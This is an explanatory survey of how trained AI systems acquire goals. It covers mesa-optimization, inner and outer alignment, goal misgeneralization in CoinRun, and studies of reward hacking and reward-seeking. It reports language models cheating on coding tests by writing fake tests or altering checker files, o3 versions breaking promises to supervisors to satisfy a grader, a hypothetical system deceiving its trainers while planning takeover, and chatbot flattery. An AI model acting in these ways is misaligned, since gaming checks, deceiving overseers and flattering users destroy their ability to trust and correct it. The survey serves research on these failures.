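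*The Mixed Instrumental Controller* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi, 2013) describes a system that combines the two kinds of control. It normally relies on stored values and simulates possible outcomes only when the information seems worth the effort. "Model-free" describes a training method, and a large network trained this way might still learn something like a model internally, so the test has to be run on the finished network.

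### Choosing an outcome and a route at once

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives the most direct defence of *joint choice*, using model-based reinforcement learning to argue against Bratman. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. The planner values an option by following a chain of actions and situations to a result. Because this chain represents the means, the planner selects a result and a way of reaching it together when it picks the option with the highest value. If so, planning is itself deliberation, an intention cannot come before planning, and there is no switch from ends to means. The abstract extends this to fine detail, such as choosing both to have a drink and how to move one's arm to pick it up.

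Choosing an end before considering the means can change which end is chosen. Suppose a meal across town is worth 10 to someone and a meal at a nearby café is worth 8. The time and money spent on travel subtract at least 4 from the value of the meal across town, while the walk to the café subtracts 1. A person who chose the better meal first and the route second would go across town, for a net value of 6. A planner that simulates whole trips would compare net values of 6 and 7 and choose the café.

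Bratman's view can accommodate this example, since someone may consider rough costs before settling on a restaurant. It requires that settling on one change the reasoning that follows.

The evidence behind the abstract comes from tasks with two stages. In a common version, each of two first choices usually leads to its own pair of second choices, but sometimes leads to the other pair. Suppose a first choice leads to the unusual pair, and the second choice is rewarded. A person who repeats what worked will make the same first choice again, while a person with a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice reaches that pair more often. The abstract treats sensitivity to these probabilities as evidence of planning by simulation, but this sensitivity does not establish such planning, because replay between choices can produce much the same pattern.

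One can also accept the whole account of simulation and reply that, in the lunch example, the values of 10 and 8 were already set when planning began. Simulation determined which meal to pursue, but not what made a meal worth having. In reinforcement learning, the reward function determines what is worth having, and it is not part of what is chosen. Joint choice therefore covers ends as particular outcomes, such as a certain meal, but not the standard used to rank them.

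### What commitment adds

If people always planned by simulating their options afresh, they would change course whenever a better option appeared. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Intention beyond desire* with simple navigation games. Players moved a figure across a map to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. Cheng and colleagues compared the players with a program that maximised expected reward, taking both restaurants into account.

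The players differed from the program in three ways. When an unexpected drift made the other restaurant the better choice, they tended to keep heading for the original one. They avoided paths that would have left both restaurants as options. They also committed to a distant destination before reaching a nearer one. The instructions had not mentioned commitment, and it could make the players take extra steps.

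These results are evidence against the idea that people recalculate everything at each step. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people choose ends and means together at the start, because a person could pick a restaurant and a route together and then stick to them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment saves mental effort and makes people more predictable to others. A planner might well behave similarly if every new calculation took effort.

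Temptation is a harder case for the simulation view. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) considers someone who must do an unpleasant task before Friday and could put it off each day. People often manage to plan the task for early in the week and then do it. The paper considers three explanations from reinforcement learning:

- The task was not really so unpleasant, since the person chose to do it.
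- The person calculated that the risk of delay was growing, and adopted a policy for controlling later choices.
- The person rehearsed the steps until they formed a single chunk.

The paper rejects all three because, in each, every decision is still about the next move, whereas an intention has to hold even when the next move looks unattractive. The explanation from risk is stronger than this suggests, since a planner that counts the risk of delay will often act on Monday without an intention. It is less able to explain why someone who would prefer to wait, all things considered, acts anyway because the matter is settled.

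*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) combines the two views, holding that people act on values but that a standing intention removes conflicting options before they evaluate them. A woman committed to one career may never evaluate a job in another, even one she would value highly. A filter based only on value could not exclude that job. *Modeling Decision Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) similarly defines will as a capacity to keep an intention beyond the moment of choice, and cites psychological studies in which people with specific plans deliberated less and persisted longer. An artificial agent could also filter options by intention, but ordinary model-based reinforcement learning does not provide such a filter.

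### Which version fits which system

Whether the thesis holds depends on the version of the thesis and the kind of system. Genetic algorithms complicate the answer for self-revision. An ordinary genetic algorithm has a fixed fitness function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) describes *open-ended* algorithms that instead favour novelty, or keep every candidate that meets a minimum standard. In some of them, the environment evolves alongside the candidates. Hamidi and Deacon argue that such a process can generate objectives that nobody included in the original problem. However, the whole population and its surroundings produce the new objective, and no single candidate revises its own.

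| System | Fixed score | Joint training | Joint choice | Self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Yes | Possible, but labels may teach only responses | Only if it has learned to search | No |
| Network bred by a genetic algorithm | Yes, in the ordinary kind | Possible, depending on what evolves | Only if a search evolves | No, though open-ended versions can produce new objectives |
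| Reinforcement learning without a model | Yes | Yes, fused in one estimate per action | No, for a table of estimates | No |
| Reinforcement learning with a model | Yes | Partly: learned from the same experience but stored separately | Yes, among outcomes in the model | No |

A person can also give a trained system an end after training. Meeden's robot car had a goal input, so anyone could switch its target by changing one number. A language model takes its task from a prompt. Training supplies a general ability to pursue ends of certain kinds, and a person supplies the particular end, much as a programmer did for the older planners. Trained systems therefore differ less sharply from planners than the thesis implies.

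### Whether one number can express every goal

The fixed-score position is most convincing if designers can put what they want into a score. In reinforcement learning, this assumption is called the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field should reconsider this and two other assumptions.

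They draw on a proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues. It treats a goal as a set of preferences among possible outcomes, including gambles between outcomes. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can reproduce those preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
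- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: delaying two outcomes by the same step shrinks the difference in their value by the discount factor, and does nothing else.

Abel and colleagues question completeness with examples from ethics. Some people think that happiness cannot be compared with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast, but using a single reward requires ranking them. Hamidi and Deacon add that grass and grasshoppers both survive, in different ways, and evolution does not rank one above the other.

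Their argument against independence is more precise. They consider an animal that has to gather food while keeping its average risk within a limit. Suppose the limit is a 2 per cent chance of meeting a predator each day. A day in an open field brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent chance of meeting a predator, while a day in the burrow brings no food and no risk. Going to the field every day breaks the limit, so it is worse than staying in the burrow. But tossing a coin each day to choose between them brings an average of 5 units of food at a 2 per cent risk, which is better than always doing either.

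No reward for field days and burrow days can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the other two, and an average cannot exceed both numbers. Subtracting 2.5 for each percentage point of risk would make a field day worth 10 − 10 = 0, the same as a burrow day, but every mixture would also score zero, so training would not favor the coin toss.

Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, so having several needs does not by itself refute the hypothesis. Needs that act as limits are the problem for it. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to recognise what they rule out by using reward, not to abandon it. They mention proofs that a single number cannot capture some goals involving risk or several criteria, and that rewards with several dimensions can express more.

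For the fixed-score position, this means that part of a designer's aim may be lost before training begins, but it doesn't follow that the trained system supplies the missing part. Designers who switch to limits or to several rewards still choose those.

### Goals and representations

So far, the learner has been given a world already divided into a coin, a key and a door. In most reinforcement learning, a designer decides both which situations the system distinguishes and what it is rewarded for. Some researchers propose that a learner could develop its goals and its picture of the world together.

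Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, start with a system that has only rewards and ask how it could acquire goals. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent wants to bring about by its own action, ignoring irrelevant differences among them. Merely increasing reward is not a goal in this sense, because it names no particular result. Their method rewrites the reward as

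reward = −(distance between goal and outcome)² + a term for the situation + a term for the action.

The system has to learn from rewards both which goal to pursue in a situation and what outcome an action produces. Suppose a robot's hand ends up at position 5 and the object is at position 7. Leaving out the last two terms, the reward is −4, and it rises to 0 when the hand reaches the object. But the rewards would be the same if the robot represented these positions as 8 and 10. The number for the goal is meaningful only once the robot locates its hand on the same scale. Rolf and Asada conclude that a system has to learn its goals and the effects of its actions together.

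In one experiment, Rolf and Asada rewarded a robot for visually striking input, without specifying a task. The robot came to represent objects as things to reach and learned to detect its own hand, and it then used these representations to guide its reaching. Nobody had specified reaching as a goal, although the researchers had chosen the reward that led to it. They also show that any reward function can be written in the form above, which makes the method widely usable. But, as with Shah's twitching robot, we cannot tell which systems really have goals by using a description that fits every case.

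*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that goals shape what a system represents. It defines a goal as a ranking of patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Patterns that the goal ranks equally form one *telic state*. Suppose a person can walk to a park by any of six routes. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six routes belong to one state. If the person also wants a coffee on the way, the same six routes divide into two states, one for those that pass the café and one for those that don't.

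This challenges the view that a planner first has a neutral map and then adds values to it. It also redescribes learning as reducing the statistical distance between the experiences a policy produces and those in a desired telic state. Amir and colleagues predict that such a learner will do well on tasks with long delays and few rewards, but their worked example is a simple choice between two levers, and it assumes that the agent already has a goal.

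Amir and colleagues also address how an agent could choose its goals. If goals determine what an agent values, using those values to choose the goals is circular, and adding preferences about preferences only moves the problem up a level. They suggest choosing a goal partly by whether the agent can use the representation that comes with it. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too distant to guide a move, so controlling the centre is a more useful goal. When a telic state is too far from the agent's present policy to reach in small steps, their procedure inserts an intermediate state and revises the goal to rank that state between the two.

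This proposal comes closest of those here to self-revision in a single agent, because the goal itself changes. But the procedure starts from an existing goal and changes it according to a fixed rule about what the agent can reach. Amir and colleagues say that building agents that generate and select their own goals is a major open challenge.

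## When the learned goal differs from the training objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms that alignment researchers most often use for the gap between a training objective and a learned goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works, and can't be determined from its results alone.

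Training processes are optimizers because they search through possible networks. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimizer* and the training objective the *base objective*. A trained network might also run a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and the objective it uses to compare its options is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that led to good scores, rather than something a person wrote.

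*Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, designers reward a robot for cleaning, and it learns to seek more dust in its vacuum cleaner. Cleaning and collecting dust go together during training, but in a new house the robot vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. This is a failure of inner alignment, because vacuuming up soil earns no reward. If the designers had rewarded the amount of dust collected, the robot might do the same thing, but the failure would be one of outer alignment.

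In symbols, with θ for the network's weights and π for its policy:

training picks the θ whose policy π scores highest on O_base

the network picks the π that scores highest on O_mesa

Training scores only the policy, so a network with the wrong mesa-objective (the goal it has learned) does just as well as one with the right mesa-objective if both behave the same way in training. The training objective, O_base, can be the negative of a loss, a discounted reward or a fitness function, so this applies to neural networks trained on a loss, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms.

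*Mesa-objective* is a narrower term than *behavioural objective*, which is what Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred from behaviour. Even a brick has the behavioural objective of behaving like a brick, and Shah's twitching robot likewise maximises a function that favours its own twitches. But a brick has no mesa-objective, and many trained networks may not have one either.

### When training would produce an optimizer

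In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so their case is theoretical. Their main argument is that training is more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer when the situations a network faces are very varied. Training can either prepare a good response to each kind of situation in advance or produce a network that works out a response when the situation arises. With more variety, training can do less to prepare for each kind.

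They express this with a simple model. Let P be the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The network does x bits of searching when it runs, and producing a network that can do this costs f(x) bits of training. The total that goes into each situation is

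(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best value of x is 1, and search raises the total only from 500 to 500.5. With fifty kinds, the best value is 25, and search raises the total from 20 to 32.5. The argument is only a sketch, because real situations overlap and nobody knows the shape of f.

Pressure towards simple solutions could also favour search, even when the task doesn't vary. A list of every turn in one very long maze may take up more space than a short procedure for solving any maze. A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect, because searching takes time. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to be more likely in networks with a large capacity and a memory for intermediate results, and in tasks that involve predicting people, who often plan. They rule out search in a table that stores a separate answer for every input.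 The lamp robot's Q-learning table therefore has no mesa-objective, although it has a goal on Butlin's account.

Training also has to be able to reach a network that searches. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms both work by small changes, so the score must rise, at least roughly, all along the path to that network. This could be a serious obstacle, because half of a search procedure may not improve the score.

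Gradient descent sets each of a network's weights directly, while natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues think that having to encode a brain in DNA favours compact solutions such as search. By the same reasoning, a genetic algorithm should favour such solutions more when it evolves a short recipe for building a network than when it copies whole lists of weights.

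### Goals that training cannot tell apart

If a mesa-optimizer appears, its objective may differ from the training objective because the training data fit both. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things, since either objective would earn the reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to reach red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

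More informative data do not always help determine which goal a system learns. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The timing shows that the light earns the reward. But a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is to light the lamp would both keep pressing the button, so training would score them equally.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons to expect a system to learn a substitute, or *proxy*, for the training objective. A proxy may be simpler to represent, and it may save computation, because a system that values the proxy directly doesn't have to calculate how each action eventually affects the training objective. The usual example is people's desire for food, which once served survival and reproduction.

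Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced proxy goals in experiments. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

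The character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the system stays competent in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the character would get stuck or die.

A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the tests. Rohin Shah and co-workers repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, a different learning algorithm that continued to learn in the test levels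 without reward information and generalised to the coin. The reward data were therefore compatible with both goals, and other features of the training determined which one the network learned.

Two further tests make it harder to say what the original network had learned. Its training method, PPO, uses one network with two outputs. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates the reward still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the character went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits the goal "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", but neither fits "get the coin".

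In another of their games, the network had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was always useful. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the screen displayed in a corner. Collecting keys had been only a means to the reward, but the network kept pursuing them when they were no longer useful.

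These experiments are weak evidence for mesa-optimizers. Reflexes for running right and jumping over obstacles could explain the CoinRun results just as well as an internal search for routes to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

### One reward, several dispositions

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a language model trained with a reward that was deliberately designed to score honest work and cheating equally. The model, which had four billion weights, wrote programs and could also write the function meant to test them. It earned 3 points if the program passed the real tests or if the model's own test function ran without an error, and another half point if the code compiled, so a correct solution and a fake test could both earn the maximum of 3.5. The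 researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task, to study how far behaviour learned under one prompt carries over to others.

The wording of a prompt can strongly affect whether a model cheats. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by altering the file that checked their answers. During training only, the researchers added a sentence saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model did "this" without errors. Two models, with seven and eight billion weights, cheated nearly every time. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared.

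In this technique, called *inoculation prompting*, developers request or permit an unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the request. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the cheating depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalised it. But a behaviour that rarely appears may still be easy to bring back. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on examples of insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Their training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models did not show the wider misbehaviour with ordinary prompts, but they did when the prompt said "You are evil" and, to some extent, even when it said only that the model writes secure code.

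In November 2025, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the wider effects of reward hacking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite it as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike those in training. They also cite it among studies in which inoculation prompting reduced this effect, although the technique can still leave undesirable habits. A plausible explanation is that the prompt changes whether cheating counts as disobedience. When the instructions forbid cheating, rewarding it strengthens whatever leads the model to disregard instructions, but when they permit it, the reward strengthens something closer to obedience.

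What a network learns also depends on its history, so training data that looks the same to a developer can have different results in different networks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat on them. When fine-tuned on examples, GPT-OSS models carried a tendency to cheat over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

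### Whether reward becomes the target

A system trained on reward might also come to pursue the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against expecting this. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

Turner argues that reward in a policy-gradient method makes some actions more likely in similar situations, and that this does not require the network to represent or value the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to that action, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because training never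 strengthened a plan to do so.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is a reply to the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that seek reward. If a robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

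Another objection relies on proofs that some reinforcement-learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These proofs assume that the learner explores widely enough or can calculate the value of every situation. Turner draws a comparison with a person who lives far from any cocaine. The drug might be extremely rewarding, but that does not force the person to travel across the world for it, because nobody learns by trying every possible action.

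Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world. A program that plans with an explicit reward function does aim at reward. For example, a chess program may assign 1 point to checkmate and search ahead for positions that earn it.

In the 2022 essay, Turner assumed that a system would acquire other motives before it had any idea of reward. Turner later acknowledged that language models complicate this, because they have read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what will score well, training can strengthen that reasoning.

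Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a tendency of this kind. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where a grader is the automatic process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this if the grader rewards what the developers want, because both motives then lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs:

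1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing what the grader prefers and what another party prefers.
2. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

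Describing two opposed parties matters because, if the documents had described only the grader, a model that followed the grader's preference might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a stage of reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

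The researchers found a similar trend for harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set those other parties against one another, the models' preferences changed comparatively little. They also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Their average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

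The results apply to coding tasks, and the method has side effects. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The definition also covers a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

Turner's follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes reward optimization from finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner classifies nearly all observed reward hacking as the latter. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement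 learning will not produce it spontaneously. A commenter replied that models such as o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", and that their idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

The o3 results support the commenter more than they refute Turner. The late version broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it did not choose reward over task completion or tamper with the grader. But its beliefs about the grader strongly influenced what it did, and that influence grew during training. To explain this, a theory that treats reward only as a force that shapes habits would have to add that one of those habits can be working out what earns reward.

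### Whether failures divide into outer and inner

Rohin Shah has argued that it is usually a mistake to sort alignment failures into outer and inner. To test this, he gave two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the first, developers train an AI system to write code changes, and programmers judge each change correctly and reward the useful ones. After release, the system forces people on "human farms" to spend all day approving useless changes. The second scenario is the same, except that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to deceive the programmers, while already planning to take over.

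Most of the researchers called the scenario an outer failure when the description left out the deception, but nearly all called it an inner failure when the deception was included. Shah points out that these answers cannot both be right. The longer description only adds information, so if it is clearly an inner failure, the shorter one must be either an inner failure or ambiguous.

Inner and outer failures are hard to tell apart partly because the training objective may have no definite value in new situations. One could describe the objective as how useful a programmer judges a change to be, or as whether a programmer approves it. The two descriptions agree throughout training, but on the human farms the programmers approve useless changes, so the failure is inner by the first description and outer by the second. A reply to Shah adds that rewards for situations that never occurred in training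 had no effect on the system, so it is odd to classify its behaviour by them. CoinRun avoids this difficulty because a few lines of code define the reward wherever the coin is in the level.

Shah also considers classifying failures by whether the feedback during training was bad, or by their root cause. Whether the feedback was bad depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, the deceptive system received good feedback and then generalised badly. But if it means rewarding useful changes only when the system made them for good reasons, the feedback was bad. Many failures also have more than one root cause. Shah would keep the distinction mainly as one way to organise a plan to first provide good feedback, then find new situations in which the system behaves badly and fix its behaviour there.

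Richard Ngo finds the distinction more useful, but shows in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that it can mean several things. The essay gives three main definitions and an intermediate one, all for systems trained by reinforcement learning:

- *By behaviour*: the system acts competently but badly in a new environment. If the original reward function would score the behaviour highly, the failure is outer. If it would give a low score, the failure is inner.
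- *By cause* (the intermediate version): a failure is outer if wrong rewards during training were mainly responsible, and inner if the main cause was the way the system tends to generalise.
- *By internal goals*: a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that closely tracks how valuable the system estimates those outcomes to be. A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented it.
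- *During continued training*: a failure after release is outer if better feedback could have changed the system's goals quickly enough to prevent the harm. Otherwise the cause lies elsewhere, possibly in rewards from earlier in training.

Whether the CoinRun network is an inner failure depends on the criterion used. Judged by behaviour, it clearly is, because running past the coin earns no reward. Judged by cause, it is less clear. Every reward in training was correct, which suggests an inner failure, but moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels largely fixed the problem. Whether this counts as correcting the rewards depends on whether the training objective includes the choice of training levels. Judged by internal goals, the answer depends on what the network represents. The coin has almost no effect on the critic's value estimates, but the actor may not represent outcomes at all.

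Ngo most often uses the definition based on internal goals, while accepting that it is less precise than the one based on behaviour. Under this definition, a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. An example is the lamp-world network that outputs five fixed moves, since nothing about its misses suggests that it was pursuing something else.

### One hard problem or two

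In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner objects to using the distinction between inner and outer alignment as a three-step plan: find an objective that captures what people want, train the system on it, and make sure the system cares only about that objective.

Turner gives the example of a system meant to make diamonds. Suppose its designers train it to choose plans that an evaluator rates highly for the number of diamonds they will produce. If inner alignment succeeds perfectly, the system cares about high ratings, not diamonds. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, so the designers need an evaluator that even an extremely capable system cannot fool. Turner thinks building one is harder than the original problem, and that the designers created this difficulty by training the system to seek high ratings.

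The alternative is to treat the loss or reward as a chisel, which a sculptor chooses for the cuts it makes, not for its resemblance to the statue. Designers could use whatever rewards lead the network to care about diamonds, even if nobody would want a system to maximise those rewards. Turner also points out that people do not acquire their values by caring only about the output of some perfect evaluator.

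This objection applies to a demanding version of outer and inner alignment, and Turner says that it does not cover every use of the terms. Paul Christiano, whose description of the two-step plan Turner quotes, also denies that one can generally divide a system into an outer and an inner part. The reward still matters under the chisel comparison. In the coding experiments, rewarding fake tests could strengthen cheating whether or not anyone regarded the reward as a statement of the designers' aims. Turner and the defenders of outer alignment disagree about whether a good reward has to describe the intended goal or only has to produce it.

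Steven Byrnes agrees that the two problems probably do not have two separate solutions, but defends the distinction for one class of system. This class is reinforcement learning with a model of the world, a planner and a learned *value function*, which estimates how good each plan is. The reward must depend only on outward behaviour. Byrnes then separates two kinds of mistake in the feedback:

- The system did the wrong thing and received a reward, or did the right thing and received a punishment. This is an outer failure.
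- The system did the right thing for the wrong reasons and received a reward, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and received a punishment. This is an inner failure.

By this standard, both of Shah's scenarios are inner failures, since the programmers never rewarded a useless change during training. The definition also helps designers choose a remedy. If the reward already tracks the desired behaviour, replacing it with a different reward based on behaviour would make things worse, so they have to change something else, such as the training environment.

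Byrnes also argues that the distinction between inner and outer alignment breaks down in two cases. The first is when inner alignment means predicting reward accurately. If the value function did this perfectly, the planner would rate highly a plan to hack into the reward system and set the reward as high as possible, so perfect inner alignment would produce a system that nobody wants. The second is when the reward depends on what the system is thinking, because the designers can then directly penalize the system for acting for a bad reason. Byrnes therefore calls the distinction a good starting point, and hopes for methods that connect the designers' intentions to the system's goals without going through both stages.

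### Where there are two objectives to compare

Assessing inner alignment means comparing a system's training objective with its learned goal, so both must exist and be definite enough to compare. All three training methods usually supply the objective. Whether there is a learned goal depends on the trained system, and we can rarely tell from the training method alone.

The training objective and the learned goal are easiest to tell apart in reinforcement learning, at least in the class of systems that Byrnes describes. The reward function is in the program, the value function is in the trained system, and the planner acts on the value function's estimates. Anyone can give both functions the same situation and see whether they agree. Not every system with a value function works this way. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates helped to train the actor, but the actor chose its moves without using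 them, so the character could run straight through the wall that the critic valued most. When people's judgements provide the reward, the training objective is indefinite in situations that nobody has judged.

With **gradient descent on labelled examples**, the loss is exact, but the network may have no learned goal to compare with it. Hubinger and colleagues do not think that image classifiers generally optimise for anything. A classifier that labels cows by the grass around them has learned the wrong feature, and calling this a wrong goal adds nothing to the description. A network trained on labels could have a mesa-objective if it learned to search, but the training method alone gives no reason to assume that it has one.

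An ordinary **genetic algorithm** has an exact fitness function, and the networks it breeds may be anything from fixed lists of moves to planners. Only the planners would have a mesa-objective. The open-ended algorithms that Hamidi and Deacon describe may also lack a fixed training objective, because the standard of selection changes along with the population. Natural selection has no written score, so its "objective" is a biologist's summary of which organisms left descendants.

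Current language models go through several stages of training, so they have no single training objective to compare with a learned goal, and there are also several candidates for the learned goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) links reward hacking to goal misgeneralization because in both cases a system improves on the available signals while drifting from what its designer cares about. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two because a hack scores well on the reward, while a misgeneralized goal scores badly. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests and then misbehaves elsewhere may show both, and how we classify the later behaviour depends on which reward we use to judge it.

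A model's learned goal is not uniform either. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, since a model may reason about graders in a coding task but not in ordinary conversation. The inoculated models behaved well or badly depending on one line of instructions. For such systems, comparing a particular training reward with the model's behaviour in a particular setting is often more accurate than asking whether a single learned goal matches a single training objective.

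## What evolution can tell us about the goals of trained systems

The CoinRun network learned to run right although its reward was for coins, but it was a small network playing a simple game. People who expect a similar gap in far more capable systems often argue from human evolution, which produced minds that can plan and can even work out how they came to exist. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised *genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations.
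2. Human beings came out of this process, and they do not aim at genetic fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection, because both keep changes that improve outward performance, whatever those changes do inside.
4. A trained system may therefore not aim at its training objective.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they draw a stronger conclusion than the one in the fourth line. They expect a superhuman AI to pursue something strange that nobody intended, with human extinction as a side effect. In the previous section's terms, they treat humanity as a failure of inner alignment.

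### Squirrels, sugar and children

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, uses squirrels to explain how selection for fitness can produce a different aim. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters and left more offspring. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to reproduce, but it would need to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. An instinct to hide nuts requires none of this understanding, so it evolved first. Similarly, sweet food used to be nutritious, so a liking for sugar led people to nutritious food without their needing a concept of nutrition, until they learned to make sweets.

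*A lot of people want kids* responds to the objection that many people do want children. It points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors, and that births per woman in the most industrialised regions have fallen from three or four in 1950 to two or fewer. It also describes an imaginary treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules, gives the child a long life free of illness, and leaves the child's personality unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most parents would be delighted, even though the child would no longer carry any of their genes. If they are right, parents value their children rather than the copying of DNA.

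Their main example of how training resembles evolution is flattery. When people reward a chatbot's helpful replies, the data fit both the aim of helping users and the aim of winning their approval. Chatbots that flatter users, including users who are losing touch with reality, seem to have learned something closer to winning approval.

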